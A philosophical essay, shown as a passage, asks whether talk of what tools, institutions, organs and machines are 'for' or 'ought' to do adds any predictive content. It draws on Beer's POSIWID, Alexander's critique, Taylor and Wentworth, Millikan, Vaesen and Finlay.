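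It is less clear what fixes the function of a tool. In the dialogue, Steve asks about a hammer whose owner now uses it only as a doorstop. He thinks most philosophers would say there is no deep fact about whether the hammer has gained a new function or kept the old one, because the answer depends on our intentions. Ramana disagrees. He thinks the hammer always had the function of a doorstop, and that it is for pounding nails because of how its matter is arranged, whatever anyone intends. Steve grants it is a fact about the hammer that it would be very helpful for pounding nails, fairly helpful for holding doors open and not much help for staying afloat.

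Design, use and shape support different predictions about the hammer. We can infer from its design that the handle is long enough to swing and the striking face is hard, and from its present use that it will be by the door tonight, not in the toolbox. We can predict from its shape and weight how well it would do a job nobody has yet given it, such as holding down papers. Someone who wants to know one of these things can ask about the relevant kind of function, and it isn't obvious that she would gain anything by deciding which kind is the real one.

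Psychologists have asked people to decide what an object is for. In the earlier experiments that Almeida and colleagues describe, participants read about a "tog", an object whose inventor made it to catch bugs but whose present owner uses it to collect raindrops. They consistently said the tog was for catching bugs. In later studies, participants read about a whole community that agreed to stop using certain metal tubes as drinking straws and to use them only as wind chimes. Most said these tubes were now for making sounds.

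These answers make sense if people attribute functions partly to predict how others will treat a thing. One owner's habit helps predict only how she will use her own tog, and anyone else who gets a tog will probably use it to catch bugs. When the whole community changes its practice, knowing what the inventor wanted no longer helps much in predicting how people will use togs.

### "The purpose of a system is what it does"

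The designers and staff of an institution may want different things, and its effects may not match what either group wants. Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, thought that we should infer an institution's purpose from its effects. In *What is cybernetics?*, an address given in Spain in 2001, Beer (2002) repeated a phrase he had used since the 1970s, "the purpose of a system is what it does". He called this a bald fact, and a better place to start than people's good intentions. Squishy Computer's *POSIWID*, named after the phrase's initials, also quotes his remark that there is no point in saying a system has a purpose that it constantly fails to achieve.

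Beer's examples were partly jokes. In one, a car company moved spare parts between garages so slowly that his car would develop new faults before his garage could repair the old ones. The company may have wanted to avoid tying up money in spare parts, but Beer saw it as a system for not supplying them. He accepted that the observer attributes the purpose to the system, and a writer in Quality Digest adds that the observer also decides where the system begins and ends. Dash (2024), in *Systems*, uses the phrase more boldly. He writes that "the machine is never broken" and recommends starting by assuming that someone designed the system to produce exactly the results it does.

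Scott Alexander argued against the phrase in April 2025 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. A cancer hospital tries to cure as many patients as it can, but cancer is hard to cure. If the phrase were true, the purpose of a hospital that cures two-thirds of its patients would be to cure two-thirds of them, and the purpose of New York's buses would be to emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide. He added that one side loses every two-sided war that doesn't end in stalemate, so the phrase would imply that half of the armies in such wars had the purpose of losing.

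Many readers replied that Alexander had taken the phrase too literally. On the most popular reading, if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, we should consider whether it is succeeding at a hidden one. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, Alexander agreed that we should consider this but objected that the phrase makes a hidden purpose sound like the only possible explanation.

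He also argued that purposes help us predict what institutions will do even when they fail. Iran's intelligence agency has repeatedly failed to keep Israeli spies out of the country's nuclear program. Someone who thinks its purpose is to stop them will expect it to question security staff and intercept messages. Without that assumption, they would have no reason to expect these actions rather than unrelated ones. Similarly, a hospital would probably adopt a cheap and easy treatment that raised its cure rate, but would fire anyone who proposed a way to bring the rate back down to 66%.

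We can apply the rent test to institutions. The baseline "the hospital cures about two-thirds of its patients" probably predicts next year's cure rate better than "the hospital tries to cure everyone". The purpose passes the test when it helps us predict what the hospital will do after something changes, such as when a new drug becomes available. But if we define the purpose as whatever the hospital does, it predicts nothing that the baseline doesn't, and by the same definition the purpose of a stone is to lie on the ground.

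A claim about a hidden purpose can also pass the test. If the car company wanted to save money on spare parts, we would expect it to have ignored customers' complaints while parts were expensive, and to have stocked more parts if they became cheap. Leah Libresco Sargeant, one of Alexander's readers, suggested asking whether a system would switch to doing the good without the bad if it could. A hospital, for example, would cure the patients it now fails to cure if it could. Alexander liked Sargeant's test but pointed out that members of an organization may disagree. A charity's donors might be glad to help the poor just as much without paying its chief executive, but the chief executive might not.

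Sargeant's question also helps with an argument in the comments at Astral Codex Ten. One commenter thought it bizarre to say that chemotherapy is intended to make patients' hair fall out. Another answered that the drugs work by killing any cell that divides, so killing the cells that grow hair is what they are supposed to do. But doctors would gladly switch to an equally effective drug that spared the hair, and some hospitals already cool patients' scalps to protect it. Someone who thought hair loss was part of the purpose wouldn't expect either.

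The answer can depend on where we draw the boundary, as with the measures of goal-directedness. In San Francisco, according to Alexander, some groups build shelters for homeless people and others try to stop the police from forcing people into them. Each group mostly does what it claims to do, and the results partly cancel out. He thinks treating them all as a single system for preserving homelessness makes the city harder to understand. Another reader argued that we can speak of a purpose nobody intended if a system adapts and continues towards the same result when people push against it. This is a form of the disturbance test, and Alexander accepted it for undesigned systems with no humans in them.

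### What people count as the purpose

Lawyers have a similar disagreement about the purposes of laws. John Yates, a fisherman, had a crew member throw undersized fish into the sea to hide them from the authorities. Prosecutors charged him under a law against destroying any "tangible object". A fish is tangible, but critics said the law's purpose was to stop people from covering up financial fraud, and the main opinion in the US Supreme Court agreed that it didn't cover fish. Legal scholars disagree about whether a law's purpose is what its makers originally wanted, what would best justify it morally, or what people use it for now.

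Almeida and colleagues ran four studies to find out which of these people go by.

| Participants | What the stories contrasted | Purpose that people favored | Did they favor morally better purposes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 145 people in the United States | The original and current purposes of objects and rules | The current one | No |
| 150 lawyers and law students in Brazil | The original and current purposes of rules | The current one | No |
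| 145 people in the United States | What a majority and a minority of a rule's makers wanted | The majority's | No |
| 101 people in Brazil with legal training | What a majority and a minority of a rule's makers wanted | The majority's | Yes |

In one story, Lord Bacon discovers old land mines on his estate and builds a wall to protect the poor families who walk across his land. Over the years he comes to despise them, and he tells his friends that he now cares only about letting in nobles. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the wall was for each purpose. In other versions, Lord Bacon makes a rule against trespassing instead of building a wall, or his motives improve with time. Participants favored the current purpose in every case, and their answers about walls and rules hardly differed.

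In another story, fifty city councillors vote to clear the houses from some hillsides. In one version, thirty of them want to raise the price of land nearby and twenty want to protect the residents from landslides. In the other version, the numbers are reversed. The American participants agreed more strongly that the law had the majority's purpose, but on average they also agreed somewhat that it had the minority's, so they seem to think that a law can have several purposes. Only the Brazilian lawyers gave extra weight to the better motive. This may be because of their legal training, but the lawyers and the other participants came from different countries, so the studies can't separate the effects of training and nationality.

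The preference for current purposes doesn't clearly support Beer. Lord Bacon's wall does much the same thing throughout the story, although he comes to want something different from it. It keeps poor people out, which prevents accidents and also leaves only nobles inside. Almeida and colleagues deliberately wrote stories in which people change both their behavior and their attitudes, so the results don't show which of the two matters more.

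The studies also show only how people talk about purposes, and such talk can fail the "paying rent" test, as children's talk about pointy rocks does. But in this case the usual way of talking probably helps with prediction. If someone cleared the mines, a person who went by the wall's original purpose would expect Lord Bacon to let the families cross his land again, while a person who went by its current purpose would expect him to keep them out.

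## Whether implicit oughts add anything

Someone who knows that a fork is for eating with may go further and say that it ought to hold food. Jessica Taylor argued in an essay that we rely on such oughts whenever we make a factual claim. When she says there is a plate on her desk, she assumes that her visual system ought to give her accurate information and that it is doing so. Many of these oughts are implicit, meaning that we hold a system to a standard that it doesn't represent. A commenter on her essay gave the example of a kettle, which ought to switch itself off when the water boils.

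John Wentworth answered that cats seem to use their eyes perfectly well without thinking that eyes are for anything. We could say that a cat implicitly assumes that eyes are for something, but he thought this interpretation pays no rent, because we could assign equally contrived oughts to a rock. He asked whether we couldn't ignore the whole subject and still expect to see the same things.

Taylor agreed that attributing beliefs to rocks isn't illuminating. But she accepted that a rock can be subject to an ought if someone uses it as a tool. For example, a rock used as a doorstop ought to stay put when the wind blows. It is not obvious what this ought adds to saying that the rock is for holding the door, or that it tends to stay put.

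### A substitution test

We can test whether an implicit ought adds anything by replacing it with something else and seeing whether we lose any prediction or explanation. Suppose a fridge ought to keep milk at 4°C. This can't mean only that it tends to, because a broken fridge at 15°C still ought to keep milk at 4°C. But other facts about the fridge also remain true after it breaks, and we can use each of them to predict what will happen.

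| Fact about the fridge | What we can expect after finding it at 15°C |
|---|---|
| Its set point is 4°C | If someone repairs the cooling, it will settle near 4°C and not at some other temperature |
| Its makers designed it to keep food cold | It has a compressor and a door seal, and some part like these has probably failed |
| Its owner relies on it | She will throw out the milk and call a repairer |

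If we already know all three facts, it is hard to think of anything more we should expect on learning that the fridge "ought" to be at 4°C. Someone who knew only that a metal box was at 15°C would learn a great deal from being told that it "ought" to be at 4°C, because she could infer all three facts. The "ought" therefore pays rent only relative to a baseline that lacks these facts.

If the owner now keeps books in the fridge, she no longer cares whether it cools food, although its makers designed it to do so. People could then argue about whether the fridge ought to be cold, even if they agree about everything they expect it and its owner to do.

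### Oughts as set points

Taylor proposed instead that someone believes "I should do X" if and only if they have something like a set point of making "I do X" true. If a mathematician believes in this sense that she should check every line of a proof, we can expect her to go back to line 12 after a phone call interrupts her there. We could test this with a disturbance, as we would test a thermostat.

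Wentworth basically agreed with the argument about set points, but thought calling them oughts led to conclusions Taylor hadn't justified. She had written that it is hard for the claim "Fermat's last theorem is true" to even be meaningful without oughts. He replaced "oughts" with "Fristonian set-points", after Karl Friston's free energy principle, and said the resulting claim was very interesting and might well be true, but that she had come nowhere near proving it.

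Taylor replied that anyone who reads the theorem must stick to the correct meaning of "+", apply "for all" to every number, and remember what she has read. She thought each of these requires a set point. Wentworth answered that it isn't obvious that representing or interpreting something requires set points. When Taylor offered a proof in numbered steps, he named two of its axioms as the most likely to fail.

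Wentworth's doubt seems right, at least for simple machines. An electronic adder turns 7 and 4 into 11 because of how its circuits connect. Nothing in a basic adder checks the answer or corrects it after a disturbance, so it has no set point for adding correctly, yet its outputs match the sums. People may be different, since they reread lines that make no sense, but psychologists would have to find out how much of our understanding depends on such corrections.

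The set-point reading also conflicts with how people use the word "ought". A smoker can sincerely say that she ought to stop without ever trying to, and Taylor would have to deny that she believes it. Conversely, a thermostat with a candle under its sensor is keeping to its set point, but its owner would say that it ought to be heating the room. To replace her "ought", we need to know what she wants from the thermostat, which we can't learn from the set point.

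### A theorem prover that prints a falsehood

One commenter objected that a computer program can make claims without relying on any ought. A theorem prover for Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, prints statements that follow from those axioms. It would print the same statements if it were part of a larger machine that had desires.

Taylor answered that we can treat what the program prints as claims or beliefs only if we interpret it as having a function, so that it could conceivably be broken. Otherwise, a program that prints "2 + 2 = 5" is just a program that prints "2 + 2 = 5". Another commenter similarly said that a program that printed grammatical statements at random wouldn't be a theorem prover, because it wouldn't follow any norms of reasoning.

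Wentworth replied that a map can match a territory without any oughts. He cited his own "Embedded Naive Bayes", in which some devices don't fit a given interpretation however we translate their outputs. Similarly, he argued, whether we can translate a system's states into an accurate description of its surroundings is a matter of fact. Taylor accepted that there are facts about whether one procedure implements another. But she said that a mathematician must follow oughts to be justified in believing that a program proves theorems, and that calling something a "map" already implies that it is supposed to correspond to something.

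Taylor's claim about maps seems too strong. The widths of a tree's rings match the wet and dry years of its life, and climate scientists use them as a record of rainfall. She could say that the scientists apply an ought to the rings by using them as a tool, but the rings matched the rainfall before any scientist looked at them.

We learn something by hearing that a program is "broken", but we could learn this from its history, without mentioning an ought. Suppose two programs both print "2 + 2 = 5". A programmer wrote the first to prove theorems but made a small error, while the second prints statements at random. Only the first is broken, and we expect most of its other statements to be true, its false ones to have a common cause, and its programmer to want to fix it. We could also infer all of this from "someone wrote it to prove theorems and nearly succeeded".

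### A source that reports X whether or not it is true

Taylor's claim that a mathematician must follow oughts to be justified in her beliefs depends on a requirement of coherence. Suppose a woman gives some statement X a probability of 0.5, and then a source reports that X is true. Let R stand for "the source reports X". If she thinks that the source would have reported X whether or not it was true, then P(R | X) and P(R | not X) are both 1, and by Bayes' rule

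P(X | R) = (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) = 0.5.

The report should leave her as unsure as before. If she is certain of X because of the report, no assignment of probabilities fits all of her beliefs. If a better source always reports X when X is true, and reports it with probability q when X is false, her probability after the report should be 1/(1 + q), which is about 0.91 if q is 0.1. She can reach 0.99 only if q is about 0.01 or less, and she can be certain only if q is zero. So if she believes there is a plate on her desk because she sees one, she can't also believe that she would have seen one even if there were none.

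The calculation is correct, but Wentworth pointed out that it applies only to someone who has beliefs about her sources. Probability theorists often assume that a reasoner assigns a probability to every statement, but real creatures don't. Most animals have no concept of reflecting on their beliefs, yet their beliefs match their surroundings. Wentworth thought that evolution should produce such creatures most often, since coherence is useful and reflection is difficult. He added that most people also have largely accurate beliefs without ever considering how they got them. Another commenter remarked that people had no trouble forming beliefs 200 years ago, when nobody knew about the visual cortex.

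Taylor limited her claim to agents who can ask why their beliefs are likely to be true. But even these agents need to believe only that their sources are reliable, not that they ought to be. The value of q for someone's eyes is a fact about her eyes. One commenter suggested rewriting Taylor's example this way, so that she believes in the plate on condition that her visual system is reliable. Taylor replied that claims about functions might be broken down like this, but that doing so is difficult in practice. That difficulty is a good reason to keep using "ought" as shorthand, but it doesn't show that the word adds anything.

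Taylor also argued that some oughts affect what we expect, because a person must follow oughts to justifiably believe that she has checked a proof. A researcher could test something close to this by planting ten errors in a proof and giving it to two groups of readers, one trying to check every line and the other only skimming. Taylor would presumably expect the first group to find more errors. Anyone who knew what the two groups were trying to do would expect the same, so we can again make the prediction without the ought.

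### The argument that wants are not physical states

Where Taylor found oughts behind every factual claim, *‘Is’ and ‘Ought’ and Rationality* finds none in anything that natural science describes. The essay, posted in 2011, argues as follows:

- If someone wants to eat an apple, then, other things being equal, she ought to eat one.
- If wanting an apple is the same thing as being in some physical state, it follows that anyone in that state ought, other things being equal, to eat an apple.
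- But no physical state implies that anyone ought to do anything.
- So wanting an apple is not a physical state.

The essayist defends the third step by considering a rock, then a virus, a bacterium, a worm and a horseshoe crab. In each case, we learn from science what the thing will do but not what it ought to do. Human beings are far more complicated, but the essayist doesn't see how complexity alone could change this.

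Some commenters objected that the argument uses "ought" in two senses. In the practical sense, we ought to do whatever best achieves our goals, but perhaps we morally ought to have different goals. In *Oughts and Ends*, Finlay (2009) gives the example of Max, who wants to evade arrest and whose best chance is to mingle with the crowd. To evade arrest, he ought to mingle with the crowd, but he may be morally obliged to give himself up. So the first step is false if "ought" is moral. If it is practical, the third step is doubtful, because it is an ordinary fact that crowds are good places to hide.

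The essayist replied that the word "goal" already goes beyond natural science, which finds only tendencies to behave in certain ways. One commenter answered with the example of a robot that seeks out light because its programmer wrote that goal into its program. Another asked how we could learn that Bob wants an apple by hearing him say so, if his words are a physical event and his want is not. The essayist thought that we can understand Bob's words as English only if we already take him to be rational, and that natural science doesn't tell us he is.

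A commenter then asked whether there could be two physically identical brains, only one of which wants an apple. The essayist compared wanting with pain, without answering yes or no. Saul Kripke had argued that water is necessarily H₂O, but that a brain state could at most happen to accompany pain, because what matters about pain is how it feels. The essayist suggested that we recognize rationality as directly as we feel pain.

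If two people had physically identical brains and identical surroundings, but only one of them wanted an apple, both would presumably reach for their apples at the same moment, and nobody could find out which of them wanted one. So the claim that a want is something more than a person's physical state does not pay rent, even though the claim that she wants an apple does.

The commenters also disagreed with the essayist about viruses. The essayist accepts that we may think of a virus as having the goal of replicating itself, and as making a mistake if it copies itself inaccurately, but considers this only a metaphor. One commenter replied that scientists do distinguish what helps a virus replicate from what doesn't. He argued that we can define "mistake" as whatever detracts from replication, and that the word is then no more metaphorical than "exothermic" is when a chemist describes a reaction.

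Accuracy and replication are different standards for judging a copy of HIV. Some inaccurate copies can replicate in the presence of a drug that stops accurate ones. Such a copy is a mistake by the standard of accuracy but not by the standard of replication. A virologist doesn't have to choose between these standards to predict how often inaccurate copies will occur and which will spread, so she loses nothing by leaving out the word "mistake".

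### Whether a deaf ear ought to hear

Biologists say that organs malfunction, which seems to imply that the organs ought to be doing something else. Millikan (2021), in *Biofunctions*, uses "proper functions" for the functions a trait has because of its history of selection. She calls these functions normative, but by a norm she means any measure from which things can depart, not a standard of good or bad. An average is a norm, and so is the regularity we have in mind when we look at the sky and say it ought to be sunny tomorrow. A deaf ear departs from what earlier ears did that helped their owners survive and reproduce.

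Cummins's functions don't provide a norm of this kind, which is why his account has trouble with malfunction. Millikan thinks this is easy to miss because we often picture a system working as its designers intended. When we read a washing machine's circuit diagram, we assume a level floor, a supply of about 110 volts and clothes free of tar. If someone pours a bucket of hot water in at the top, we can't tell by looking at the machine whether this is part of its normal operation or an interference with it.

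The philosopher Paul Sheldon Davies argued that a history of selection doesn't provide such a norm either. Natural selection favored hearts that could pump. If the category defined by this history includes only things that can pump, a heart that can't pump doesn't belong to it and so isn't failing to meet its standard. That heart does belong to the broader category of hearts, but not everything in that category has pumped successfully. Metapsychology's review of Davies's book *Norms of Nature* concludes that any norm we apply to such a heart comes from our interests and not from its history.

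This argument seems weaker for a heart that pumped for sixty years before it failed. Such a heart once belonged to the narrower category, and Davies would need a further reason to say that it no longer does. Hearts defective from birth are a harder case. In Holt-Oram syndrome, a mutation in a single gene often leaves a hole in the wall between the two sides of the heart. Millikan's supporters could say that such a heart still belongs with other hearts because it developed in nearly the same way, but they would have to say how similar the development has to be.

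A cardiologist can predict from how hearts work that blood will leak through a hole in a patient's heart, and that the patient will do better if a surgeon closes it. She doesn't need to follow this debate to do so, and Davies and Millikan would presumably predict the same. Millikan can easily accept this, because she defines what a heart is "supposed to" do by its history, so she doesn't claim the ought is a further fact.

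### Pens, batteries and old cars

Tools and machines are a better case for the view that oughts add something. In *How Norms In Technology Ought To Be Interpreted*, Vaesen (2006) replies to philosophers such as Joseph Raz and Jonathan Dancy, who think that norms apply only to people because only people can have reasons to act. One could defend their view by saying that claims about what a machine ought to do only state what we expect, or that they are really about what its designer ought to have done.

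Vaesen has a counterexample to the first defence. If you drop a pen, it ought to fall, but you wouldn't complain to the manufacturer if it floated. You would, however, call it a bad pen if no ink came out when you tried to write. Ought and expectation can also conflict. Suppose you find you left your car's headlights on and they are now very dim. You don't expect the car to start, but you may still say that it ought to.

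His counterexample to the second is a car that won't start because it is old. It is a poor means of transport, but nobody can design a car that lasts forever, so the designer may have done everything she ought to have done.

These examples show that we can't always replace an ought with a prediction of what the machine will do next. But the claim that the car ought to start still helps us predict what would happen in other circumstances. If the headlights have drained the battery and nothing else is wrong, the car will start once someone charges it. The worn-out car would presumably need several new parts. A car's owner may also "expect" it to start in the sense of demanding that it start, even when she is sure it won't. If we know what she demands, we can predict that she will be annoyed and may take the car to a garage.

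If we remove all of this, only the judgment that the car is bad remains. This too may have practical consequences, since a person who relies on a bad car will often be late. Vaesen defends norms for machines mainly by their usefulness. If we know that a machine is an adder, we can say it ought to produce 11 when we enter 7 and 4, even if we don't know how it works inside. If it produces 12, we know what to investigate. He thinks the question of whether such norms are "genuine" matters less and can wait.

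### Oughts relative to an end

An adder ought to produce 11 only if it is to count as an adder. Stephen Finlay argues that every ought is conditional in a similar way, and that we can define all of them by probabilities. He starts with predictions such as "It ought to rain tomorrow", which he takes to mean roughly that rain is more likely than any relevant alternative. When we say what someone ought to do in order to achieve an end, the word has the same meaning, but we also assume that the end comes about. In symbols, in order to achieve an end E, someone ought to do A if

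P(A | E) > P(B | E) for every alternative B.

Finlay, in *‘Ought’*, describes Theseus in the Labyrinth, hurrying to kill the minotaur before it kills his companions. He has to choose one of three doors. His chance of success is 0.5 if he takes door A, 0.3 if he takes B, and zero if he takes C. We begin by treating him as equally likely to choose any of them. If we then assume that he succeeds, the probability that he took door A is

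0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3 + 0) = 0.625.

The probability is 0.375 for B and zero for C. So Theseus ought to take A, although he could take B, and he must not take C.

The assumption that he is equally likely to choose any door is important. Suppose instead that Theseus has a superstition about doors and takes B nine times in ten, and A otherwise. If he succeeds, the probability that he took B is

(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.84.

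We would then have to say that Theseus ought to take the worse door because he usually does. Finlay avoids this by ignoring any evidence about which option a person is inclined to choose. He thinks we do this whenever we ask what someone ought to do, and compares it to Kant's idea that a person who is deciding must regard herself as free to choose any of her options. But someone predicting what Theseus will do would be foolish to ignore the superstition.

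One objection to Finlay's analysis is that the surest way for Max to evade arrest might be to shoot himself, yet nobody would say he ought to. Finlay replies that we mean evading arrest unharmed, or that we don't count suicide among the relevant alternatives. This is reasonable in Max's case, but if we could add unstated ends whenever the analysis gave the wrong answer, no answer would count against it. We should therefore state the end before we work out the probabilities.

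Finlay extends his account to moral oughts, which he thinks also depend on ends that speakers leave unstated. Many philosophers reject this, partly because it implies that two people with different ends don't really disagree when one says an act is wrong and the other says it isn't. But we can accept his account of what a fridge or a fugitive ought to do without accepting it for morality.

On this account, even a stone that nobody is using is subject to oughts. If a stone near the top of a hill is more likely to reach the sea by rolling west than by rolling east, it ought to roll west to reach the sea. This is true, and useful to someone who wants the stone in the sea. But it is just as true that the stone ought to roll east to reach the quarry, and nothing about the stone makes one of these ends more relevant than the other. We can find the relevant end for a fridge in its set point, its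 makers' intentions or its owner's needs, and for a cat we can use whichever goal best predicts what it does. Once we know the end, what the thing ought to do depends on which means are most likely to achieve it.

### Oughts that guide action

It may be unfair to judge an ought by what it predicts. In 1957 the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If the man buys margarine when butter is on his list, he has made a mistake in his shopping, but if the detective then writes down butter, the mistake is in the detective's list. An ought can work like the shopping list. When a fridge that ought to be at 4°C is at 15°C, we repair the fridge, whereas someone who had predicted 4°C would have to revise her prediction.

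Finlay suggests that claims about means and ends seem normative to us because they are well suited to giving advice. According to *Sam Harris and the Is–Ought Gap*, the word "ought" isn't essential even when giving advice. To persuade you to do something, I should tell you facts that will motivate you. If they don't, either I chose the wrong facts or you misunderstood them. The word "ought" only helps you follow the argument.

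This seems right when there is time to give all the facts. But a traveller who asks the way may be told only that she ought to turn left, and she can act on this without knowing where the other road goes. The advice gives her control over where she ends up, which counts as rent, and it can turn out to be bad. However, she learns only that turning left will probably get her where she wants to go, and a local could have helped her just as much by saying that instead.

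We usually can't reason from what ought to be the case to what is. Still, moral claims can imply factual ones. For example, someone might argue that it is wrong to eat anything that feels pain, that it isn't wrong to eat oysters, and therefore that oysters don't feel pain. *Ought to Is* (2017) calls research of this kind "moral science", assumes that it is illegitimate, and tries to explain why. We can be fairly confident that a fridge that ought to be cold is cold, but only because we know from opening fridges that most of them work.

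The "paying rent" test doesn't apply to an ought that someone uses purely as an instruction. "Keep the milk at 4°C" makes no prediction, so scoring it in bits would be a mistake. The test does apply if someone adds that milk lasts longer at 4°C, or that the fridge is already subject to this standard whether or not anyone cares about the milk. The first claim is easy to check by storing two bottles of milk at different temperatures. The second adds nothing to what we already expect from the fridge's set point and history.

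An instruction also needs someone who can follow it. A woman who says that her doorstop ought to be heavier can find a bigger stone. If someone says the same of an unused stone on a hillside, the ought has nobody to guide, and we must again ask what it predicts.
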